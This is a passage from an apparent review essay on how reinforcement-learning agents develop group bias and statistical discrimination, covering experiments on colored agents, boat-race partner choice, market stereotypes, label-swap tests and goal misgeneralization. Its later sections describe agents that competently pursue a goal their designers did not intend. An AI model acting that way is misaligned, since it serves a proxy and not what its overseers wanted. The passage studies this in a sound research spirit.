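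The network receives red and blue as different numbers, and what it learns about one color carries over only partly to the other. It can therefore learn to favor one color instead of approaching anyone with a headband. More carries over between two similar purples, which would explain why the bias was smaller there. Once the agent begins to favor red, it also gets more practice with red, and the other red agents are starting to favor red too.

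Blue partners pay just as well, however, and the agent keeps running into them. A simplified learning rule shows what happens next. Suppose every interaction pays 1 and the agent at first expects 0 from both colors. After each interaction, it moves its expectation for that color a tenth of the way toward the actual payment. After *n* interactions with one color, it expects 1 − 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>. If four interactions in five are with its own color, its expectations develop like this:

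| Total interactions | Expected from own color | Expected from other color | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The gap opens within about twenty interactions and takes more than a hundred to close. Köster and colleagues found that the real agents also took longer to unlearn the bias than to acquire it. If a wall or an 8:0 ratio keeps an agent from ever interacting with the other color, the agent continues to expect nothing from it, and the gap never closes.

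So neither self-esteem nor concern for reputation is necessary for favoritism, though both may still matter in people. But the experiment doesn't reproduce what happened in Bristol. A boy in the Klee group favored other Klees even though he had no more experience of them than of Kandinskys. Red agents have a long history with other reds, so once training is under way they are not strictly a minimal group.

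### One bad member in each group

People often find it easier to tell apart members of their own group than members of other groups. Psychologists use "individuation" to mean telling group members apart and treating each by its own record. To study individuation in agents, Köster and colleagues gave each agent a single distinguishing pixel and trained them at a ratio of 7:1. Interacting with one particular agent of each color caused a freeze longer than the usual 16 frames, which left less time to earn rewards. The length of this freeze varied between runs.

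Agents learned to avoid the harmful individual of either color when the delay was long, but avoided neither when it was short. With delays in between, they were better at avoiding the harmful individual of their own color than the one of the other color. When the distinguishing pixel was darker and harder to see, agents needed a longer delay to learn the difference.

Failing to recognize one individual can make its whole group less attractive. Suppose one agent in each group causes a delay of 96 frames and the others cause a delay of 16. A red agent that recognizes the slower red one can avoid it, and waits 16 frames after every interaction with a red partner. If it can't recognize the slower blue one among eight blue agents, it waits an average of 26 frames after interacting with a blue partner. It therefore waits less with red partners, even though the blue agents are no worse than the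 reds.

In runs where agents were much better at individuating their own color, they also tended to have a larger group bias. The correlation was *r* = 0.63 over 13 runs with the brighter pixel and 0.58 over 13 runs with the darker one. With so few runs, both estimates are imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 0.1 to 0.9 for the first and just above 0 to 0.9 for the second.

Köster and colleagues think that agents generalized from the individual that lowered their reward to the rest of its group, which made the bias worse. That may be right, but the correlations don't establish it. If agents in some runs happened to interact little with the other color, they would be bad at telling its members apart and also biased against it, without one causing the other. The length of the delay also varied across these runs and could have affected both.

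Treating others as individuals does not always reduce favoritism, either. In *Emergent in-group bias*, Miletitch and Raviv (2026) gave robots in a swarm a memory for particular partners and made their tendency to interact with each one depend on past dealings. In-group bias emerged even though the robots had no group markers.

### A fair agent in biased company

An agent can have balanced training and still end up interacting mostly with agents of its own color. Köster and colleagues trained some agents only on a balanced 4:4 server. They then put two red and two blue agents from this group into a game with two red and two blue agents from the biased 6:2 setting, with learning turned off for all eight.

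The evenly trained agents now interacted more with their own color. An interaction needs only one agent to fire its beam, so when a biased red agent seeks out reds, the evenly trained reds also interact with reds more often. Learning was off during the test, but had it been on, this unequal experience might have made the evenly trained agents biased too, as it had the others.

### Did color really carry no information?

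Köster and colleagues write that there was no "rational" reason for an agent to distinguish partners by color. The rules give no such reason, but one could arise from what the agents learn to collect. An agent's reward depends on what its partner has collected, and the headband signals only that the partner is ready. Suppose the red agents, who play mostly with each other, all learn to collect green resources, while the blue agents collect blue ones. A red agent carrying green items would then earn more with a red partner. Its preference would be statistical discrimination, like that of the players in Efferson and colleagues' experiment who learned what triangles and circles predicted.

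Most of the results would also fit this explanation. Two populations separated by a wall could settle on different resources without losing anything. The more they interacted, the more they would gain by collecting the same resource, so the bias would shrink with contact and with training.

Simple learners do form habits tied to markers. *The emergence of segregation* (Ozaita, Baronchelli and Sánchez, 2020) models 500 agents, each with one of two fixed markers, who play a game in pairs. Each player chooses one of two actions, and both receive a reward of 1.5 if they choose the same one and 1 if they don't. An agent keeps separate probabilities of choosing each action for partners with its own marker and partners with the other. It also has an aspiration level, which is the reward it regards as satisfactory. A reward above this level makes the agent more likely to repeat the action with that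 kind of partner, and a reward below it makes the agent less likely to.

The outcome depends on the aspiration level:

- At 1 or below, no payment disappoints, so agents stick with whatever they happened to do early on and match about half the time.
- Between 1 and 1.25, agents match almost every time. Those with the same marker settle on one action among themselves, and the population settles on one for partners with different markers.
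- Above 1.25, disappointment dominates, agents keep changing their actions, and they again match about half the time.

If one action earns a higher reward than the other, every agent adopts it and the markers stop mattering. The game used by Köster and colleagues treats all three resources alike, so it meets this model's condition for markers to matter. However, the model's agents start with separate probabilities for the two kinds of partner, whereas the red and blue agents had to learn from pixels that color could matter.

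People were less inclined than the agents to use the markers. In *Ethnic markers and the emergence of group-specific norms*, Ozaita, Baronchelli and Sánchez (2022) had groups of 10 or 20 people play a similar game wearing virtual blue or yellow hats. Most groups ignored the hats and settled on one action. But players with different hats were always in the same group, while red and blue agents spent at least half their time apart, which gave separate habits more chance to form.

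Köster and colleagues anticipated the problem and repeated the standard experiment at every ratio with only one kind of resource in each episode. The two populations could then not settle on different resources, so any remaining bias would have to come from familiarity. This is the right control, and their explanation depends on it. However, they put the result in a supplementary figure, and the main text does not give the size of the remaining bias. The control also used only the standard layout, so separate habits could still explain part of the very high bias in the experiment with the wall.

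A difference in how much each color collected would not explain why each population preferred its own color. Even with one resource, a partner who has collected more items yields a larger reward, so color would still predict reward if blue agents collected more than red ones. But both populations should then prefer blue partners.

### Own color or familiar color?

A red agent may prefer reds because it has had the most practice with them, rather than because they resemble it. In the standard experiment, each agent had the most practice with its own color. Separating the two explanations would require training red agents among blue ones.

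*Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish* (McGraw, Lee and Wood, 2024) describes a 2004 experiment on real zebrafish. Engeszer, Ryan and Parichy raised newly hatched fish for several months among companions with one of two pigments. The fish later preferred the pigment they had grown up with, whatever their own was, and spent about 62 percent of their time near fish that had it.

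McGraw, Lee and Wood built artificial fish to test whether general-purpose learning could produce the same preference. In their earlier paper, *Parallel development of social preferences in fish and machines* (2023), they raised four orange fish in one virtual tank and four blue fish in another. Each fish saw through a small camera and was rewarded only for curiosity, with a larger reward the worse its network predicted what it would see next. After a million steps, the researchers turned off learning and let each fish swim between two shoals that behaved identically, one orange and one blue.

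The fish spent an average of 85.9 percent of their time with the familiar color. All eight preferred it, but five spent over 90 percent of their time with it and the other three only 55 to 63 percent, although all had the same learning method and similar surroundings. Unlike the agents behind the wall, these fish could learn from sight alone, because their reward came from what they saw.

Curiosity can lead to a preference for the familiar. In a bare white tank, the other fish are the hardest thing to predict, so a curious fish learns to follow them. McGraw and colleagues argue that learning then has to stop, as it does in young animals with a sensitive period, because otherwise the fish would keep looking for something new and probably lose the preference.

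In the later experiments, fish that grew up alone showed little or no preference, and the preference was weaker when McGraw and colleagues cut the curiosity reward to a thousandth of its strength. But all the artificial fish raised with others had companions of their own color, so the evidence that familiarity can outweigh resemblance comes only from the real zebrafish.

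## When color and behavior disagree, which does a trained agent follow?

The red and blue agents in Köster and colleagues' experiment came to prefer their own color even though the rules gave color no meaning. In other settings, a marker does predict behavior, at least for a while. An agent might train among purple players who mostly cooperate and teal players who mostly don't, and then move to a setting where color predicts nothing. If it still chooses a purple partner who has just failed to cooperate over a teal one who has just cooperated, it is following color rather than behavior.

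The players who learned what triangles and circles predicted were practicing statistical discrimination, which Arrow and Phelps described in the early 1970s. Economists distinguish it from taste-based discrimination, a preference for one group for its own sake, which Becker described in 1957. *Inequality's Economic and Social Roots* (2025) points out that taste-based discrimination can lead to statistical discrimination. If a group is shut out of good jobs because others dislike it, its members have less reason to invest in skills, and employers' low expectations then come true.

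The early models of statistical discrimination covered a single meeting, such as a job interview. But people who work together learn what their partners are like, and a sensible employer should then stop judging them by their group. Duéñez-Guzmán, Comanescu and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether agents trained by reinforcement learning also stop relying on the group in *Perceptual interventions ameliorate statistical discrimination in learning agents* (2025), which grew out of their preprint *Statistical discrimination in learning agents* (2021).

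### Six players and a river

In their game, six players cross a river eight times per episode to reach apples on the other side. Each boat needs two rowers, an idea the researchers took from the philosopher David Hume. Before each race, barriers block the boats while the players walk around on the bank. When the barriers lift, the players pair up and board, and nobody can enter a boat that already has a pair. Players who fail to cross in time are out for the rest of the episode, so a bad partner can make an agent miss later races too.

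A player can paddle, which works well only if the partner paddles too, or flail, which is safe but earns little. Each race is therefore a stag hunt, like the game that Imagawa and colleagues used with people. Paddling counts as cooperating and flailing as defecting.

Every player is either purple or teal and has a badge, a two-by-two pattern of dark gray and white pixels that identifies the player within the episode. Badges change between episodes, so an agent can't learn in training that a particular badge belongs to a good rower. It has to notice who paddles during the episode, remember that player's badge, and look for it before the next race.

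Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues trained each agent in a community where half the players always paddled and half always flailed. Half the players were purple and half were teal. The researchers controlled how closely color matched rowing style, a setting they call the training bias. At a training bias of 1, every player of one color paddled and every player of the other flailed. At lower values there were exceptions, so an agent that looked only at color would sometimes choose badly.

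In each episode, the agent met five players drawn at random from this community. On average it met as many purple players as teal ones, so this experiment leaves out the unequal contact that Köster and colleagues studied. The agent's own color didn't matter either. A purple agent could learn to seek out teal players if they were the ones who paddled, which would be the opposite of in-group favoritism.

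The researchers trained each agent for a billion steps, then froze its weights and moved it to a community where color and rowing style were unrelated. Most of the agents had a memory module that carries information from one moment to the next, so even a frozen agent could learn during an episode that a certain teal player paddles, if training had taught it to keep track of how individual players row.

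### Scoring the choice of partner

The researchers recorded how often each agent shared a boat with each of four types of partner. They combined these shares into a discrimination index, *D*. If PC and PD are the shares of races with purple cooperators and purple defectors, and TC and TD are the same for teal, then:

*D* = |PC − PD| + |TC − TD| − |PC − TC| − |PD − TD|

The vertical bars mean that only the size of a difference counts, so a preference for teal gives the same score as an equally strong preference for purple. The first two terms compare cooperators with defectors of the same color, and they grow when the agent chooses by behavior. The last two compare purple with teal partners who behave the same way, and they grow when it chooses by color. Here are two examples:

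| Agent | PC | PD | TC | TD | Calculation | *D* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chooses mostly by color | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.20 − 0.20 | −0.20 |
| Chooses by behavior | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 + 0.30 − 0 − 0 | +0.60 |

For an agent that leans toward both purple players and cooperators, the index simplifies to 2(TC − PD), so its sign depends only on the partners for whom color and behavior disagree. In the top row, the index is negative because the agent rowed with purple defectors more often than with teal cooperators.

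A score of zero is harder to interpret. An agent that chooses partners at random has a share of 0.25 for every type and scores 0. An agent that finds one purple cooperator and rows with it in every race also scores 0, even though this is close to the best it can do. The index records whom the agent sat with but not how it rowed, so it measures choice of partner rather than cooperation.

### Eight races were not enough

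In the first race, an agent knows only its partners' colors, so it makes sense to choose the color that paddled more often in training. By the eighth race, it has had seven chances to see who paddles. An agent that made full use of what it knew would have a negative index in the first race and a positive one in the last.

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues ran each agent through 600 episodes. Without help, the agents had a negative index in both the first and last races. They kept choosing by color even though they would have earned more by choosing known cooperators. Agents trained at a bias of 1 came close to the theoretical limit for choosing by color, so they were clearly able to reach the seats they aimed for and get the partners they wanted.

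Agents without memory could not remember who had rowed well, and they did worst and earned less. But agents with memory did only slightly better and remained strongly biased.

The index also fell roughly linearly as the training bias rose. But if purple players paddle even slightly more often than teal ones, an agent that only maximizes reward and has only color to go on should choose purple every time. Slightly reducing the training bias should then make no difference. The researchers suggest that the agents were hedging, because with only five partners drawn at random, color is a poor guide in some episodes. Reducing the correlation in training made the agents less biased, even when some correlation remained.

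### Why the agents kept choosing by color

One of the two explanations Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues give is that the best strategy is hard to find. The agent has to watch how players in other boats row while rowing its own, remember their badges, and find them again on the bank. Learning only part of this is probably of little use, since remembering a badge doesn't help an agent that hasn't noticed how the player wearing it rowed. "Sit with a purple player" is a much simpler rule, and it starts to earn the agent reward early in training.

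The other explanation is that choosing by color reinforces itself. Suppose four in five purple players paddle and only one in five teal players does. When the agent tries a teal partner, it gets a flailer four times out of five, and training makes it less likely to try teal again. It then spends most of its time with purple players, who usually paddle, and this strengthens its preference for purple. It gets little practice with the teal players who paddle, so it has little chance to learn that some teal players are good partners too.

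The agent correctly learned that purple partners were better on average in training, but it mistakenly relies on color even when a partner's behavior contradicts it. In the simpler model by Ozaita and colleagues, markers stopped mattering when one action earned a higher reward, because every agent could switch to it. In the boat race, paddling together also earns a higher reward, but the players who flail never switch, so color stays useful throughout training.

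People can get stuck in a similar way. *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration* reports that a rewarding first encounter can discourage people from trying alternatives that are just as good or better. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* that language models also develop biases about invented groups that don't differ. Those are stronger cases of self-reinforcement than the boat race, where color predicted behavior at first.

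### A crown for good rowers

If the agents failed because good rowers were hard to identify, making those rowers easier to identify should help. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues trained more agents, which saw a crown on any player that had paddled for at least 75 percent of its rowing in the latest race. The crown was always accurate, but the researchers varied how fast it faded, which determined how much an agent still had to remember when choosing a partner.

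| Rate of fading | When a perfect cooperator's crown disappeared |
| --- | --- |
| 0.02 | Soon after the race ended |
| 0.005 | Halfway through the time for eating apples |
| 0.002 | Halfway through the time for walking around before the next race |
| 0 | When players chose their next partners |

The longer the crown lasted, the higher the index in the last race and the more reward the agents earned. When the crown didn't fade, the average index in the last race was positive at every training bias except 1. The index in the first race hardly changed, since nobody had earned a crown by then.

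At a training bias of 1, the crown was redundant because every player of one color paddled and no player of the other did. Crowns appeared only on players the agent would have chosen by color anyway. An agent that looked for crowns would have received no more reward than one that looked at color, so training gave it no reason to learn about crowns. In the test, some teal players had crowns and some purple players didn't, and only the crown was a useful guide. But the agent was now frozen and could no longer learn what the crown meant.

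Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues suggest that developers could correct a biased system during deployment, without retraining it, by highlighting relevant information. But their agents had the crown throughout training, and no experiment added one for an agent that had trained without it. The agents at a training bias of 1 suggest that this might not work, because they still chose by color after seeing crowns for a billion steps. These agents can use a signal only if using it has earned them reward, whereas a person would understand a crown if someone explained it, and a language model might too.

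The researchers also acknowledge that a perfectly accurate crown gives an upper limit on what such a signal can do. A crown that is inaccurate or controlled by someone with bad intentions could make matters worse.

### Awareness and stickiness

The crown might have worked by helping agents find new cooperators or by helping them stay with old ones. To distinguish these two effects, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues built a mathematical model of an agent with three parameters. Bias, *b*, is the probability of choosing a purple partner when the agent has only color to go on. Awareness, *ω*, is the probability that an agent looking for a new partner chooses a cooperator of either color. Stickiness, *s*, is the probability that an agent whose partner cooperated gets the same partner again.

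The agent chooses by color in the first race. In later races:

1. If its last partner cooperated, it rows with that partner again with probability *s*.
2. Otherwise it needs a new partner, and with probability *ω* it picks a cooperator.
3. If that fails too, it chooses by color.

Suppose cooperators are equally common among purple and teal players, as in the test. If the agent never keeps a partner, its index after the first race is *ω* − (1 − *ω*)|2*b* − 1|. An agent that chooses purple nine times in ten when it knows nothing else then needs an awareness above 0.44 for its index to be positive. The model gives the following values for this agent in the eighth race:

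| | Stickiness 0 | Stickiness 1/3 | Stickiness 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Awareness 0 | −0.80 | −0.60 | +0.19 |
| Awareness 0.5 | +0.10 | +0.27 | +0.47 |
| Awareness 1 | +1.00 | +1.00 | +0.60 |

Awareness makes a large difference to the index when stickiness is low. Stickiness matters much less unless it is close to 1, and at full awareness it even lowers the index. An agent that always keeps a good partner is likely to keep one it found in the first race, when it was choosing by color, and the way the index counts color lowers that agent's score. The agent loses nothing by keeping this partner, because all its partners cooperate from the second race on.

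The trained agents kept the same partner about a third of the time, compared with a fifth of the time for random choice. The researchers attribute the difference to disqualified players leaving fewer partners to choose from. The crown had almost no effect on how often agents kept a partner. It did raise awareness, which changed little when crowns faded fast but jumped when they lasted longer. So the crown helped agents find cooperators of any color, but it did not help agents stay with them.

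The model and the agents are only loosely comparable because their awareness scores use different scales. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues measured an agent's awareness as the share of races in which it rowed with a cooperator. An agent that chooses at random scores one half on this measure but 0 in the model. Agents with no crown or a weak one scored below one half, so they belong in the top row of the table, where the index is negative unless stickiness is very high. The researchers think these agents scored so low because cooperators tended to pair up with each other first, leaving mostly defectors. They consider it very unlikely that the agents preferred defectors, but can't rule it out.

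The model also doesn't explain why the agents' bias rose linearly with the training bias, because it assumes this relationship by taking *b* directly from the training community.

### When the partners are learning too

The players who paddled or flailed in the boat race did so no matter what the agent expected of them. Gelpí, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Social coordination perpetuates stereotypic expectations and behaviors across generations*, studied what happens when the partners can adapt. In their game, agents chop wood, mine stone and sell what they collect to a "market decider", a separate neural network. Most agents are much better at one activity than the others. When an agent comes to sell, the decider guesses whether it is bringing wood or stone, and the sale goes through only if the guess is right. The decider can't see the goods, only a 16-digit binary code that identifies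 the agent.

At first, Gelpí and colleagues assigned the codes at random. In a population of 300, the decider learned to treat agents as individuals, using each one's skills to predict with 95 percent accuracy what it would sell.

The researchers then used three of the digits as a group label. In one kind of group, half the agents were skilled choppers, a quarter were skilled miners and a quarter were skilled builders. In another, miners were the majority and choppers a minority. The decider still had the full code for every agent, so it could have learned each one's skill as before. But it learned what was typical of each group sooner than it learned individual skills, and began to expect wood from everyone in a group of mostly choppers.

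A miner in that group earns nothing by bringing stone, because the decider guesses wood. It can sell wood, but it is bad at chopping, and every sale gives the decider more reason to expect wood from the group. Agents with the minority skill increasingly collected and sold what the decider expected from their group. The share of their collecting that matched their skill was about 21 percentage points lower than among agents in the experiment with random codes, and the matching share of their sales was 11 points lower. They also earned less, while agents with the majority skill earned more.

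In a population of 100 agents, the decider mostly judged members of the minority by their own skills, but in a population of 600 it judged them almost entirely by their group. A larger population gives the decider more individuals to learn about, while the group label is no harder to learn.

Gelpí and colleagues then replaced the agents, a fifth at a time, with newcomers whose skills were unrelated to their group. After five rounds, none of the original agents remained and the label no longer predicted skill. The newcomers behaved even more stereotypically than the agents they had replaced, because the decider rewarded them for meeting its expectations. Finally, the researchers replaced the decider with an untrained one. It learned the same stereotypes from the agents, and the population as a whole earned less than it had before the replacements.

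The stereotype survived because the old and new generations overlapped. The newcomers always faced a decider with established expectations, and the new decider faced agents that had already adapted to the old one. Gelpí and colleagues never replaced both at once. If they had, the stereotype would have been lost, though chance differences might have started another.

In the boat race test, color predicted nothing, and agents that chose by color lost reward. In the market, however, the label kept predicting what agents would sell long after it had stopped predicting what they were good at. A decider that relied on the label was often right, so its accuracy wouldn't reveal a problem. A researcher would need to know the agents' skills, or change the label and see what happened, to find one.

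The researchers also had 447 people play the game against recordings of the artificial agents or the decider. People playing a minority agent increasingly gave in to the decider's expectations as the game went on. People playing the decider judged agents by their color. Those who saw the market after all five replacements overestimated the share of a group's members who had its typical skill by about 19 percentage points. Their stereotyping was not meaningfully related to how much they approved of social hierarchy in general. On average, they thought the game was more fair than unfair.

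### Arbitrary labels in a population

In *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026) gave each simulated agent an uninformative label, A or B. They programmed the agents to favor their own label, rather than having them learn to, and studied how this favoritism affects a population.

The agents tell one another their opinions on yes-or-no questions. When an agent hears an opinion it shares, it trusts the speaker more, and it learns from speakers it trusts. Some agents also have a bias of strength *b*. They add *b* to their sense of agreement when the speaker has their own label and subtract *b* when the speaker has the other label.

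Even without bias, the agents split into two camps that distrusted each other, but these camps were unrelated to the labels. When enough agents favored their own label, trust followed the labels. Whether opinions did too depended on how the bias was distributed. When every agent had a bias of 0.5, the alignment between opinions and labels was 0.60 on a scale from −1 to 1. When only half the agents were biased, but twice as strongly, it was 0.03. The unbiased half kept disagreeing along lines unrelated to the labels, so agents distrusted the other group without disagreeing with it.

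Caticha and colleagues also compared their learning rule with a language model. The model's opinions shifted in the predicted direction in 94.7 percent of 550 measurements, and its trust did so in 86 percent of 712. These tests covered only the basic rule, without the bias toward a label, so they don't show that a language model would favor its own group. The simulations suggest that testing agents one at a time isn't enough to predict how a population will divide, because the outcome also depends on how many agents are biased.

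## When team color always marks the partner, how can a label swap show what was learned?

In the boat race, some purple players flailed and some teal players paddled, so Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues could see whether an agent followed color or behavior. Games between fixed teams offer no such comparison, because teammates share the agent's color and reward and usually help it, while opponents do none of these.

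DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents are a well-known example. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained thirty agents for about 450,000 games in a version of the shooting game *Quake III Arena*. Teams of two tried to carry the opposing team's flag back to their own base. The indoor maps had a red base and a blue base, and every player could see on the screen which team it was on. Under the game's standard scoring, a player gets 6 points for capturing the flag and 5 when a teammate captures it. The trained agents won more often than strong human players, but their win rate doesn't show how they recognized a teammate.

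### Three policies with the same score

Suppose an agent always plays for red. Its teammates, all red, always help it, and its opponents, all blue, never do. At least three policies fit this training:

- *Help red*: help any red player.
- *Help my color*: help any player whose color matches the agent's own.
- *Help the helpful*: help any player that behaves like a partner.

In every training scene, the red players are also the ones who share the agent's color and the ones who help. The three policies therefore choose the same action in the first scene, which leads to the same second scene, and so on to the end of the game. They earn the same reward, so training can't favor one over the others, no matter how many games are played.

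Real training slightly favors learning to follow color. An agent can see color at once but needs time to judge behavior, so following *help the helpful* may lose it some points at the start of each game. A network may also find color easier to learn than behavior. Neither effect shows what a particular agent has learned.

Jaderberg and colleagues assigned their agents to red or blue at random for each game. That rules out *help red*, since an agent following it would help its opponents whenever it played for blue. The other two policies still earn the same reward.

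*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls game levels "distinguishing" if the intended goal and a substitute for it lead to different behavior. Ordinary team games have no levels that distinguish color from behavior in this way, so researchers have to build some.

### Three ways to swap the colors

A label-swap test shows what an agent learned by changing only the markers. Researchers freeze a trained agent, return it to a familiar scene with a helpful red teammate and two hostile blue opponents, and change some of the colors. The table gives each policy's response to the teammate, who behaves the same way throughout.

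| Whose color changes | *Help red* | *Help my color* | *Help the helpful* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Everyone's, including the agent's | Stops helping | Helps | Helps |
| Only the teammate's | Stops helping | Stops helping | Helps |
| Only the agent's | Helps | Stops helping | Helps |

Exchanging everyone's colors can't show that an agent tracks behavior, because teammates still share a color afterward and an agent that matches colors behaves as before. The test would be especially uninformative for the Capture the Flag agents, which played about half their games as blue and would just see another ordinary game. Recoloring only the teammate is more useful, because only an agent following *help the helpful* would still help that teammate. Any two of the three swaps together are enough to tell the three policies apart.

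An agent might also stop helping because it has never seen itself in blue and plays badly in an unfamiliar scene. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* deals with a similar problem by also measuring how well each agent pursues the substitute goal. For teams, this means checking whom the recolored agent helps instead. If it defends the blue opponents instead of its red teammate, it is matching colors, but if it wanders around and helps nobody, it is probably confused.

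With only two colors, a policy of helping red looks the same as a policy of avoiding blue, but testing with a green teammate would distinguish them. Researchers should also make the colors equally bright. *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (2020) did this by giving each group the same three color values, 200, 100 and 50, in a different order. In Capture the Flag, researchers would also have to decide how to handle the colored bases and the team shown on the screen, since an agent could still use those after the players changed color.

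There appears to be no published label-swap test of a major team-game agent. Jaderberg and colleagues studied what their agents' networks represented and found a neuron that was active only when the agent's teammate held the flag. This shows that the network tracks what its teammate is doing, but not that it would recognize a teammate in the wrong color. Researchers have relabeled language models, and *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that when models had false labels, agreement tended to follow those labels.

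### Crossing color with behavior

A real agent may use both cues, in which case the useful question is how much it relies on each. Researchers can measure this by testing it with four kinds of partner. The partner has the agent's color or the other color, and it is helpful or unhelpful. Suppose an agent cooperates at these rates:

| | Helpful partner | Unhelpful partner | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
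| Own color | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Other color | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| Average | 65% | 35% | |

The marker effect is the average rate for partners of the agent's own color minus the average for partners of the other color, or 75 − 25 = 50 percentage points. The behavior effect is the average for helpful partners minus the average for unhelpful ones, or 65 − 35 = 30 points. This agent responds to both cues, but more to color. It cooperates more often with an unhelpful partner of its own color than with a helpful partner of the other color. The same kind of choice determined the sign of the discrimination index in the boat race.

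Team training contains only two of the four combinations: helpful partners of the agent's own color and unhelpful players of the other color. The agent's rates for these are 90 and 10 percent, and the 80-point difference is the sum of the marker effect and the behavior effect. The same rates could come from an agent that responds only to color, only to behavior, or to both. Only the two missing combinations can show how the 80 points divide between the two effects.

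Reporting all four rates is useful because averages can hide how an agent treats partners within each color. An agent with rates of 90, 40, 20 and 10 percent, in the same order, also has a marker effect of 50 and a behavior effect of 30. But its cooperation rate is 50 points higher with helpful than with unhelpful partners of its own color, and only 10 points higher in the other color. It distinguishes between individuals mainly within its own color, much as Köster and colleagues' agents were better at avoiding the harmful individual of their own color.

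For the comparison to be fair, red and blue partners must behave identically. If partners react to the agent and the agent cooperates less with blue ones, the blue partners may become less helpful. Researchers can avoid this by using scripted partners or replaying recorded moves. They should also test the agent half the time as red and half the time as blue. If the agent is always red, the marker effect can't distinguish *help red* from *help my color*.

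With 1,000 episodes for each kind of partner, the standard error of each effect in this example would be about 1.3 points. The estimates would be precise for one trained network, but a second network trained the same way could rely on different cues.

### Crossing markers in people

Psychologists have used a similar design to study how people sort strangers. Earlier research suggested that people automatically notice race, sex and age. In 2001, Kurzban, Tooby and Cosmides proposed that people notice race only because it often indicates who is allied with whom. If so, people should notice race less when something else indicates alliances better.

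Participants saw photographs of members of two feuding basketball teams, each paired with a statement by that person, and later tried to remember who had said what. Both teams had Black and white players, so race did not predict team. When people misremember who said something, they tend to name someone they put in the same category as the speaker, so their mistakes show how they sorted the speakers. *Can race really be erased?* reports that crossing race with team greatly reduced the tendency to sort people by race. Kurzban and colleagues replicated the result themselves. Johnson and Cesario later failed to replicate it, although their results were in the same direction.

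*The Content of Our Cooperation, Not the Color of Our Skin* describes further experiments with speakers who belonged to two charity groups. In one experiment, everyone wore a gray shirt, so participants had to work out the groups from the conversation. They still sorted speakers less by race than participants who saw no groups. When the memory task suggested that the groups were important, participants no longer showed significant sorting by race for female speakers. Crossing the groups with sex did not reduce sorting by sex in the same way.

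Cosmides and Tooby also co-wrote this later work, so it is not fully independent support. It measures memory, and people might remember a person's team without being any kinder to her. But it suggests that people, unlike the boat-race agents, can stop relying on a familiar marker within a single session when it no longer predicts who is on which side.

### When following the color is correct

A large marker effect is not always a fault. In Capture the Flag, a red agent gets points when its red teammate captures the flag, even if that teammate has ignored it all game. The agent gains nothing when a blue player succeeds, however friendly that player has been. It is right to use color to decide whom to help, because color indicates whose success it will share.

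In *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning* (2022), agents depend on the marker even more. They play a prisoner's dilemma with random partners and see only each partner's team. Their reward depends on their teammates' games as well as their own. Because an agent can't tell individual partners apart, it can't reward or punish them individually and can only vary its behavior by team.

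Neither case is in-group favoritism in the strict sense, because the two groups differ in what their success is worth to the agent.

When researchers turn a red teammate blue but let it go on scoring for red, an agent that abandons it loses reward. This choice shows that the agent relies on color, but it isn't clearly a mistake, because color had been a perfect guide in every earlier game and the agent may have had no other sign of who shared its points. The case for calling it a mistake is stronger when the agent has had time to see that color is misleading, as in the boat race, or when developers move the agent to a setting where color has nothing to do with reward.

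### Do networks seize on color?

When two cues always agree, reward doesn't determine how much an agent relies on each, so that depends on what the network happens to learn. The clearest evidence comes from agents that look for objects, not partners. In 2022, Di Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered them a yellow gem and a red line. The agents generally went to the gem, as if they had learned to look for yellow things rather than lines. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues a goal its designers didn't intend.

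In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler maze to find out why. The first 100 differed only in their random seed, a number that determines the network's starting weights and the mazes it sees. Most also preferred the yellow gem to the red line. But when the line was green instead of red, many agents preferred it.

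The reason seems to be how a computer stores color. The network receives an image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue light, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. Some agents apparently learned to find the yellow line by its green light. To these agents, a green line looks just like the original, whereas a yellow gem has the wrong shape. Other agents used the red light, which the gem has and the green line lacks. So an apparent preference for shape could come from an arbitrary choice between color channels, and that choice could change with the seed.

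To check this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 more agents on black backgrounds and had them choose between a red line and a green one. The agents split roughly evenly. Their choices explained 56 percent of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so the color channel matters a good deal, but other factors matter too. In another set of 512 agents, trained to find a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still good at mazes.

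A label swap on a team-game agent could go wrong in the same way. If the agent recognizes teammates by their red light, it might accept a yellow or purple partner as red and reject a green one. Researchers who tried only one new color or tested only one trained agent could reach the wrong conclusion.

More recent work has found that agents do not always favor color. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects that combined one of three colors with one of four shapes, then tested which of two objects each agent reached first. Overall, shape influenced the agents' choices more than color. An agent trained to find a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, but one trained to find a red diamond strongly preferred red things and showed little preference for diamonds. Black, which was also the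 color of the maze walls, influenced choices least.

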